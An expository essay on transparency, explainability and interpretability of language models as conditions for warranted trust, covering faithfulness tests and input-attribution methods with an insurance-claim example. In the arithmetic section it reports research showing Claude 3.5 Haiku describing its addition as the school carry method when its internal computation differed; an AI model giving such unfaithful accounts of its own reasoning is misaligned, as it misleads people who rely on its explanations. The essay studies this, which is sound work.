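# Transparency, explainability and interpretability of language models as conditions for trust

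## What would it mean to trust a language model's output?

Regulators, researchers and users ask for transparency, explainability and interpretability in artificial-intelligence systems, usually because they think nobody should trust a system that lacks them. The demand is most pressing for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies use them for work that affects people's money and health, and their engineers cannot tell by inspecting a finished model why it gives a particular answer. Whether the demand is reasonable depends on what "trust" means and which of the three properties someone is asking for. Both questions are easier to answer with a rough idea of how a model turns input text into output text.

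### From text to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Claim" may be a single token, while a rare surname may be four or five. The model first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the numbers by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to them. It also mixes in information from other tokens, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings".

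The multipliers are the model's weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The numbers that the layers compute while processing a text are the model's activations, and they are new each time. A program sets the weights during training. It runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Further rounds of training adjust the weights so that the model tends to produce answers that people, or other models, rate highly.

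The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities: the probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds, and no step compares the text with the facts.

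### One letter and three requests

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to read customers' claim letters and flag some for its fraud investigators. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) lists insurance fraud detection among the existing uses of AI. The insurer gives the model each letter, followed by the question "Should an investigator look at this claim?" Its software uses only the model's scores for "yes" and "no". For a letter from a woman whose kitchen flooded five weeks after she took out her policy, the scores are 2.1 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no". Applying softmax to these two scores gives "yes" a probability of 0.71. This is above the insurer's threshold of 0.6, so the insurer sends the letter to an investigator and delays payment.

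A regulator who hears of this might ask what data the model was trained on and what the insurer tested it for. These are questions about transparency, which is openness about a system's data, training, weights, tests, versions and use. The woman is more likely to ask why the model flagged her letter. She wants explainability, the possibility of giving a person an account of why the system produced a particular output. An engineer might ask where the 2.1 came from, including which activations in which layers pushed up the score for "yes" and what those activations stand for. The engineer is asking about interpretability, the possibility of understanding the computation inside the model that produces its outputs.

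A full answer to one of these people can leave the other two without an answer. The insurer could publish every training document and every weight without helping the woman understand her letter. It could instead tell her that the claim came suspiciously soon after the policy began, and keep everything else secret. That explanation might not be faithful, meaning that it might not match what went on in the model. An engineer with a copy of the weights could try to trace the computation without knowing which old case files had shaped it.

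People commonly blur these differences. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, as tabulated in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), list explainability under transparency. An institution can then satisfy "transparency" on paper by publishing documents without answering the claimant's question.

### Trusting a model to do what?

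Jacovi and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers kept naming trust as the purpose of explainable AI without defining it. They start from a simple definition in sociology, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust requires vulnerability, so a person must first perceive a risk, which means seeing some outcome as both bad and possible. A claims handler who acts on the model's flags takes a risk because a false flag offends an honest customer and a missed fraud costs money.

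When Jacovi and colleagues discuss loan applicants who trust a credit-scoring model, they specify that the applicants have a choice about its use. The woman with the flooded kitchen has no such choice. She bears the risk without having accepted it, so it is doubtful that she trusts the model in this sense, however confident she may be in it.

The risk condition also rules out a good deal of research. On this account, experiments that ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing bad happens to the volunteers if the model errs. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations of text-processing models. By their rough criteria, only two or three of the datasets involved both enough reading to make people depend on a model and real harm from a wrong answer.

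They then ask what the person trusts the model to do, and argue that all trust in AI is trust that the model will keep to some explicit or implied "contract". The insurer's model might have to catch most fraudulent letters, to flag customers with foreign names no more often than others, or to keep medical details out of its output. It can meet one of these contracts and break another, so each needs its own test. A contract also holds only within a context. A model that does well on household claims may do badly on travel insurance if its training data included few letters about travel claims.

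Even "the model is correct" is a contract that is hard to pin down. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, but whose errors may follow a pattern. If, to use invented figures, the insurer's model is right on 80 per cent of letters about water damage and 20 per cent of letters about theft, and the two kinds are equally common, its average accuracy is 50 per cent. Yet a handler who knows the pattern knows which flags to act on. Trust in correctness therefore depends less on the average than on whether the user can tell the cases the model handles well from those it handles badly. An explanation that reveals the pattern makes the model more useful without changing its weights.

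Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. Either can exist without the other. People misuse a system that they trust beyond its abilities and neglect one that they trust too little, so more trust is not a goal in itself. If the insurer's model cannot tell fraud from bad spelling, the handlers should distrust it, and an explanation that led them to do so would serve its purpose.

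### Warranted trust

Trust in a trustworthy model can still be unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted, for a given contract, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether one could, at least in theory, change the person's trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an attractive interface. A company with a large budget tends to produce both a good model and a professional-looking interface. If a handler trusts the flags because the interface looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because she would trust it just as much if someone ruined the model. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a 2018 study which found that a clinical display could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

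A chatbot's prose is part of its interface. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) points out that generative systems increasingly produce socially persuasive responses even when their factual reliability varies. Fluent, courteous writing may therefore increase trust in a language model without making it more reliable, as the attractive screen does for the insurer's model.

Philosophers use "warranted" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because its target really is trustworthy. If the model is good, the handler charmed by the screen has well-grounded trust, but that trust is still unwarranted by the causal definition. The causal definition seems more useful for deciding whether to depend on a system that its maker may update next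 month, because it picks out the trust that would change along with the model.

Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from the definition. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, then change its real trustworthiness by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

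To try this, the insurer could ask forty handlers to rate their trust in the flags, swap in a version that flags letters at random behind the same screen, and ask for new ratings a month later. The swap has to change only the model's accuracy. If the worse version also writes clumsier summaries, trust may drop because of the prose. The ratings may also fail to show whether handlers rely on the flags. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and that the link between them is only probabilistic. It cites an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A handler might report less trust and still forward every flagged letter, so the insurer would have to record both trust and reliance.

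The literature does little to settle these questions. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,156 empirical articles and described a field whose concepts are so fragmented that its findings are hard to compare. Jacovi and colleagues themselves say that methods for distinguishing warranted from unwarranted trust are underdeveloped.

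The insurer's experiment would be most instructive if it produced no change. The look of the screen might have won the handlers over, or they might never learn how the investigations end, in which case they had no way of noticing that the flags had become random. A model's quality can cause people to trust it only if they have some evidence of that quality, whether from results, published tests or an explanation of the output. The causal definition doesn't specify where this evidence must come from, and much of the argument about openness is about that question.

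### The objection that machines cannot be trusted

Many philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. Annette Baier, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, held that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that breaks and lets its owner oversleep has not betrayed her. Ryan applies this distinction to AI. He grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it, but argues that it has no motive of goodwill and cannot answer for what it does. He concludes that people therefore rely on AI rather than trust it, and that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from those who develop and use it.

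Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI whether or not it has any, so "reliance" misdescribes their attitude. This may well be right about people's psychology, but Ryan can still call the attitude misplaced trust. Nguyen gives a better answer in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He argues that one kind of trust is relying on something while no longer questioning whether it will hold. A climber can trust a rope in this way. With an old rope, the climber needs to know whether that particular rope is still sound after the use it has had, so this is not disguised trust in the manufacturer.

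The definition of warrant holds whichever side of the dispute is right, because one can replace "trust" with "reliance" throughout and still ask whether a handler would rely on the flags less if they got worse. The objection does matter for two other things, the first of which is responsibility. If the flag on the woman's letter was a mistake, the insurer owes her an answer and must not avoid giving one by calling the model untrustworthy.

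Whether openness about a language model justifies trusting its output depends partly on what that openness is evidence for. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an essay on diagnostic AI in medicine, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) use "trust" only for parties who can be held to account, such as developers, regulators and hospitals, and "reliance" for the single output. They argue that good grounds for trusting those parties are not enough to justify relying on an output, because accuracy figures describe a population and a doctor has to decide about one patient.

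The insurer's case shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose 20 of 1,000 letters are fraudulent, and the model flags 18 of them but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 honest ones, or 5 per cent. A regulator might reasonably approve of a company that achieved and published these figures. Yet only 18 of the 67 flagged letters, about 27 per cent, are fraudulent. Hanhart and Zohar go further and hold that a population figure entails nothing about the individual case. That is logically correct, but 27 per cent is still evidence about the woman's letter if nobody knows anything more specific. The figure becomes misleading if she belongs to a group on which the model errs more often than average, and Hanhart and Zohar stress that the errors of such systems do fall on whole groups at once.

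### Three readings of "precondition"

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that openness is a precondition for trust comes apart into three claims, which need different evidence.

The claim that transparency is a condition for trust may mean that people will not trust a system that is closed to them. This is a psychological claim, which surveys and experiments can settle. An attractive interface can win trust while disclosing nothing, which counts against the claim. Openness may still tend to raise trust, but that is not by itself a reason to recommend openness, because the added trust might be unwarranted.

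It may instead mean that trust cannot be warranted without openness. On this reading, users can judge a model's quality only through disclosure, explanation or an understanding of its internals. A handler who has followed two years of a model's flags to the end of each investigation looks like a counterexample. Her trust would fall if the flags got worse, yet she has seen neither the training data nor the weights. Jacovi and colleagues allow for such cases by distinguishing "extrinsic" trust, which is based on a model's behaviour, from "intrinsic" trust, which is based on its reasoning. It is harder to say how far such a record can support trust in a large model.

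On the remaining reading, trust may be warranted without openness, but nobody can check that it is. The handler's trust may follow the model's quality even if neither she nor the regulator can show that it does. To run the three-step test, someone has to be able to alter or replace the model. To verify the handler's record, someone has to know that the model in use is the one the record covers. The insurer could do both privately, without disclosing anything to its customers. So this version of the claim is incomplete unless we specify who must be able to check: the woman who wrote the letter, the handler, the regulator, or an outside auditor acting for all of them.

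## How does explaining an output differ from interpreting the model?

A simplified version of an engineer's account of where the score of 2.1 came from would sometimes tell the claimant with the flooded kitchen why the model flagged her letter. But a language model can also give a clear, sensible explanation of its answer that does not match how it computed the answer. Researchers have traced this in a simple arithmetic problem.

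### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers do not agree on names for the two activities. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he sorted the meanings he found under two questions. The first, "How does the model work?", concerns what he calls transparency. The second, "What else can the model tell me?", concerns post-hoc explanations, which draw further information from a trained model, such as a written justification or a similar past case.

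Lipton uses "transparency" to mean that people understand the model's mechanism, not that developers publish data or test results. He describes three levels: people can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, say what each part of the model means, or prove how the training procedure will behave. Large language models do poorly at all three. Lipton also warns that simpler kinds of model are not always transparent, since a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) can grow until it is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

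Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as they state in a footnote. This works for their argument, which concerns whether an account of a model is accurate. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates "local explainability", which concerns a single output, from "mechanistic interpretability", which concerns the model's inner workings. It also records an older convention, by which a model is interpretable only if people can understand it without extra tools. By that convention, no large language model is interpretable, and "mechanistic interpretability" of one would be a contradiction in terms. Readers who find these words in a regulation or a product brochure therefore have to check what the writer means by them.

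### The two activities side by side

Atakishiyev and colleagues define each activity formally. For a model *f* and an input *x*, a local explanation is a simpler function *g* that behaves nearly as *f* does on inputs close to *x*. The chosen *g* minimises *L*(*f*, *g*) + λΩ(*g*), where *L* measures how far the outputs of *g* differ from the model's near *x*, Ω measures the complexity of *g*, and λ sets the weight given to complexity.

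For the claimant's letter, the insurer could feed the model slightly altered copies and record what happens. If deleting the sentence about the policy's start date lowers the score for "yes" from 2.1 to 1.0 and leaves the score for "no" at 1.2, the probability of "yes" falls from 0.71 to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.6. Without looking inside the model, the insurer can then tell the claimant that the date made the difference. However, the definition does not fit everything the survey lists under local explainability. For example, a paragraph in which the model justifies its own answer is not a function that anyone can run on neighbouring inputs.

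A mechanistic explanation uses the weights and activations to identify what parts of the model do. It approximates the model's output *f*(*x*) as *F*(φ₁(*x*), …, φₖ(*x*)), where each φ is a part with an identifiable role and *F* is the way the parts combine. In the insurer's model, one φ might detect that a policy is new and another that the damage involves water.

| | Explaining an output | Interpreting the model |
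|---|---|---|
| Object | One output for one input | The computation, or a part of it |
| Question | Why this output? | What do the parts compute, and how do they combine? |
| Access | Often only inputs and outputs | Weights and activations |
| Typical evidence | The output changes when someone alters the input | The output changes when someone alters the activations |

The columns overlap in practice, and Lipton says his own division is not absolute. Some methods for scoring input words use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as an account of the whole model, but researchers also use it to trace the computation behind a single output.

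### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published an example in which both kinds of account exist for the same output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. Attribution graphs are partial maps of the internal features behind an output. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for a concept or property.

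Researchers gave the model the sum 36 + 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the sum: a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other handles only the last digits: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. The paths combine near the end of the computation to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

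The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph did not show it. The researchers also traced the 95 in the longer conversation to check that the extra text had not changed the computation, and they found the same set of features.

The model's explanation of a sum can differ from its method because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations in its training text, which describe carrying the 1. It learned to produce sums as training adjusted its weights until the right digits became probable, and this did not require the method to match the explanation. Lipton had already observed that people, too, may decide by one process and explain by another.

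An experiment also supports the parallel paths. The feature for 6 plus 9 became active even in text that contains no visible sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Counting 36 volumes on from 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

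These are selected successes, though. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. According to Anthropic's plain-language companion, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. So a graph is a well-supported but partial account, and the method may have missed other processes.

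The school method is the better explanation for someone who wants to know whether 95 is correct. She can redo it on paper, and it justifies the answer regardless of what happened inside the model. But it is a poor guide to the model itself. An engineer trying to repair faulty sums would waste her time looking for the carried 1, and she wouldn't learn that the same machinery helps to date journal articles. With the account of the parallel paths, she can decide where to intervene and predict what should happen when she does, but that account is a poor way to convince anyone that 36 and 59 make 95.

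A wrong explanation also does less harm in arithmetic, because anyone can check the answer independently, while the claimant cannot check her score. If the insurer attributes the score to the start date of her policy, she might send proof that she had been insured elsewhere for years. If the score actually depended on her spelling, the proof would leave it almost unchanged, and she would have wasted her effort rebutting a reason that had not affected it.

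### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Claude's explanation that it added the numbers by carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it got 65.7 per cent right. When they blanked out the questions and left only the documents and the options, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0 per cent of cases. Random guessing among four options would have matched about a quarter of the time. A faithful explanation of many of these answers would not mention the question, and most readers would think the explanation was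 wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful in settings where people act on them. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. Lipton adds that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has sometimes disguised racial or gender discrimination.

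People therefore cannot measure faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with the reasons that human annotators consider correct has the same flaw, because when a model errs for bad reasons, a faithful explanation must show those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that claims of faithfulness need testing for models that are supposedly interpretable by design, such as the simple ones that Cynthia Rudin favours.

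### An unfaithful explanation that helps

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that explains its outputs with heat maps, which colour each word of the input according to its supposed importance. The system colours random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps with coloured words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve, although the colours are unrelated to how the model reached its outputs.

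In the insurer's office, the model flagged 67 letters, of which 18 were fraudulent. Such a system would colour words like "boiler" and "Tuesday" in the 18 fraudulent letters and commas in the 49 honest ones. If the handler pursued only the letters whose heat maps looked sensible, she would catch every flagged fraud and bother no honest customer. An experimenter who judged the heat maps by her results would give them a perfect score.

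The experimenter would have measured the correlation between how plausible the explanations were and whether the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that their example is extreme, but any such correlation, however weak, will improve users' performance even if the explanations are entirely unfaithful. The imagined system also needs some way of detecting when the model is wrong. All of the benefit to users comes from that signal, which the insurer could display directly as a warning.

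In this example, the handler's trust follows the model's correctness letter by letter, so it is warranted by the causal definition, even though she is mistaken about why the model flagged any of them. Warranted trust therefore does not always require a faithful explanation. People do need one to contest a reason, repair the model, or predict what it will do with a kind of letter that nobody has tried.

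### What tests of faithfulness take for granted

If neither opinions nor results are adequate tests, researchers have to compare explanations with the model's reasoning, which they cannot observe directly. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use and identified three assumptions behind them, without necessarily endorsing those assumptions.

**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, researchers can show that an explanation method is unfaithful by finding two models that always agree but get different explanations. They can also test the fidelity of an explanation that makes predictions itself, such as a short list of rules, by running it and the model on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. If the explanation cannot make predictions, people can try to predict the model's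 output from the input and the explanation alone.

The sum of 36 and 59 shows how this can fail. The school method reproduces every sum that Claude gets right, so it would score very well on fidelity, but it is a false account of what the model did. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a similar failure in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 8 + 6 = 2. It reports that networks of similar structure learned different algorithms for the same task, and switched sharply from one to the other as their width and attention strength varied.

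These algorithms may not count as different reasoning. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks of both types and argues that, despite their low-level differences, they carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The model assumption is therefore incomplete as well as doubtful, because "the same reasoning" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a level of description.

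**The prediction assumption** applies the same idea to one model and two inputs. It holds that when the inputs are similar, the model's outputs match if and only if its reasoning was similar both times. To test an explanation method, a researcher slightly rewords the claimant's letter, checks that the model still flags it, and compares the two explanations. If they differ greatly, the method fails. The test is better at refuting a method than at confirming one, because confirmation would require checking a vast number of inputs.

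A test that expects an explanation to stay the same when rewording leaves the output unchanged can wrongly fail a faithful method. Ju and colleagues built a two-stage model in which one part selects words from a film review and the other sees only those words when it judges whether the review is positive, so they could observe which words the model used. They then searched for rewordings that preserved the meaning and the verdict but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10 per cent of the words changed, 31.8 per cent of the reviews had a version for which the model selected none of the words it had originally selected, even when synonyms were counted as identical. With 20 per cent changed, the figure was 50.5 per cent. An explanation that stayed the same across such a pair would be wrong. Because the researchers searched for the worst cases in a specially built model, the figures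 do not show how often ordinary rewording has this effect, but they do show that an unchanged verdict is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, especially when only two verdicts are possible.

**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps rely on something like this assumption because they give each word its own score. The usual test is erasure, which means deleting the highest-scoring words and seeing whether the output changes.

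Independence fails easily, for example when the claimant mentions the start date of her policy twice. Deleting either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.71, because the other is still there, but deleting both lowers it to 0.45. A method that deletes one sentence at a time would give each mention a score of zero, even though the two sentences together decide the outcome.

### Degrees of faithfulness

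Since all the assumptions have exceptions, a determined critic can find a counterexample to almost any explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that much of the literature did this, and they expected it to continue indefinitely. An explanation that people can read is an approximation that leaves information out. If there are more ways of processing a letter than there are explanations, at least two different processes must share an explanation, which cannot match both exactly. Every method can therefore be called "not faithful", so the label doesn't help anyone choose between them.

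They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one model but not another. Within a single task, it might be reliable only for some groups of similar inputs, or even only for some single inputs. The insurer could then use a method for household claims without having to show that it is faithful for every possible letter. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites later studies in which the faithfulness of importance scores depended on the task and the model. That supports a graded standard, but it also means that good results in one setting are weak evidence that a method will work in another.

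Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition of faithfulness to others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one for scores of how much each part of the input mattered. The scores are faithful relative to a chosen set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if they predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ. If the score for a sentence predicts that deleting it will lower the probability by 0.30 and the real drop is 0.26, the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.05 and fails at 0.03. The definition also requires the model's training to have covered such altered inputs. Otherwise a letter with a missing sentence may confuse the model, and the resulting output would reveal little about how it handles complete letters.

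A graded standard needs a scale, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, one explanation of the claimant's flag might point to the start date and another to the size of the claim. Deleting the date lowers the probability from 0.71 to 0.45, while deleting the size lowers it only to 0.60, so the date looks like the better explanation. But the probability is 0.50 when the model receives only the date and 0.68 when it receives only the size, so by this second measure the size looks better.

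Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the demand for faithfulness leaves several choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. These choices, they conclude, have to be justified by the setting. They applied this idea to the notices in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, and found that the setting settled some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but left others open. For the claimant, deletion seems the more relevant test, because she wants to know whether the insurer would have paid her promptly if the reason it gave had not applied.

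## Can the input words explain an output?

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The insurer is doing this when it deletes the sentence about the policy's start date and sees the probability of a flag fall from 0.71 to 0.45. Researchers use several formulas for the score, and these can give different results even for a text of two words.

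Suppose a sentiment model gives the probability that a film review is positive. It gives 0.50 for an empty text, 0.90 for "good", 0.40 for "not" and 0.10 for "not good". How much did each word contribute to the 0.10?

### Four ways of scoring two words

Erasure deletes one word at a time and gives word *i* the score *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*), where *f*(*x*) is the output for the whole text and *f*(*x* without *i*) is the output when word *i* is missing. The score is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 for "good" and 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 for "not". These add up to −1.10, although the whole text lowered the output by only 0.40 compared with the empty text. The sum overshoots because both deletions break up the phrase "not good", so erasure counts the effect of the phrase twice.

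Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoids this double counting. It starts from a baseline input *x*₀, often a list of zeros in place of each token, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. Along the way it adds up the gradient (the output's sensitivity) for each input number:

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*₀ + α(*x* − *x*₀))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

To apply this to the two words, we need outputs for words that are only partly present. Let *g* and *n* run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "good" and "not". The function 0.50 + 0.40*g* − 0.10*n* − 0.70*gn* reproduces all four outputs. As both words fade in together, the gradient for "good" falls from +0.40 to −0.30 and averages +0.05, while the gradient for "not" averages −0.45. These averages are the words' scores, and their sum, −0.40, equals the difference between the outputs for the whole text and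 the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness. In a real model, a point halfway along the path from a list of zeros to the numbers for "good" does not correspond to any word.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model *g* to the results. For text, *g* is usually a weighted sum over the words present, with a limit on how many words may have a weight. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

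Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. If all four versions of the review count equally and *g* also includes a constant, the best fit gives "good" a weight of +0.05 and "not" a weight of −0.45. If "not good" counts fully, each single word counts half and the empty text counts a tenth, the weights become −0.16 and −0.66. So whether "good" counts for or against a positive verdict depends on a setting that most readers of the explanation never see.

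Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to text, they add the words in every possible order and average the change that each word makes when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other words. "Good" raises the output by 0.40 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.30 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is the average of these changes, +0.05. "Not" lowers the output by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.80 if it is added after "good", so its value is −0.45.

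| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| LIME, equal weighting | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| LIME, close copies favoured | −0.16 | −0.66 | −0.82 |
| Shapley values | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

Three of the rows agree only because the example is small. They usually differ with more words and a real network. Shapley values also do better than erasure on the start date, which the claimant mentions twice. Erasure gives each mention zero, but Shapley values give each 0.13, half of the 0.26 that they contribute together.

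This fairness takes a lot of computation, because exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of the words. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the best-known software for the purpose, estimates the values from a sample. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues add in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) that there is no clear rule for what "removing" a word should mean. Deleting it leaves an odd sentence, and replacing it with a placeholder may introduce a change in the output that the placeholder itself causes.

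### What a score per word leaves out

The word "good" raised the output by 0.40 on its own and lowered it by 0.30 after "not". Its Shapley value of +0.05 averages these two effects and describes neither, which makes "good" look as if it hardly mattered. The interaction between the words drives the output. This is the effect of the pair beyond the two separate effects: 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.50 = −0.70. The Shapley formula splits the interaction equally, adding −0.35 to each word's score, and nobody can then recover it from the scores.

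A second model gives 0.50 for the empty text, 0.55 for "good", 0.05 for "not" and 0.10 for "not good". The words don't interact in this model, since "good" always adds 0.05 and "not" always subtracts 0.45. These amounts are its Shapley values for "not good", and they are the same as the first model's. Yet deleting "good" raises the first model's output from 0.10 to 0.40 and lowers the second's from 0.10 to 0.05. Someone who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell whether deleting "good" will raise or lower the output.

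Another kind of explanation picks out a few words as the rationale for the output, without scoring them. The ERASER datasets come with two measures for rationales. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the predicted label falls when the rationale is removed from the text. Sufficiency is how much that probability falls when the model sees only the rationale. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

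If "not" is the rationale for the negative label, both measures can be calculated from the model's probabilities. The model gives "not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.80. With "not" alone the probability is 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.30. The rationale is necessary for the label but doesn't fully account for it, because "not" needs something to negate. Choosing "good" instead would give a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.80, which is worse on both measures. Unlike the single scores, the two measures together give some indication that the label depends on the words in combination.

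### An accurate model with bad reasons

Crude scores can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup. The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method before chatbots, and its only input was which words appeared in a post. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back from training, which would lead most people to trust it.

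LIME showed that the classifier's predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem. Removing the headers didn't fix it, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

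The experiment is a fair example of input attribution correcting unwarranted trust. It worked because the fault was in single words and readers could tell that "Host" is not evidence of atheism. If the classifier had relied on an odd combination of ordinary religious words, a list of word scores would have looked reasonable and the fault would probably have gone unnoticed.

### The dispute over attention

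Many language-processing models use attention, the step that mixes information from other tokens into a token's own numbers. For each mixture, the model computes weights that add up to one, and a token with a larger weight contributes more. These weights seem to be ready-made importance scores, and researchers often coloured the words of a text by them and presented the picture as an explanation.

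*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the practice of using attention weights as explanations on recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a text one word at a time. Attention weights were often uncorrelated with importance scores based on gradients. Jain and Wallace also found replacement weights that were very different from the model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. If most of the weight can move from "brilliant" to "performances" without changing the model's verdict on a review, it is hard to maintain that the verdict was positive because of "brilliant". One possible reason is that a recurrent network passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the numbers for "performances" may include information about "brilliant".

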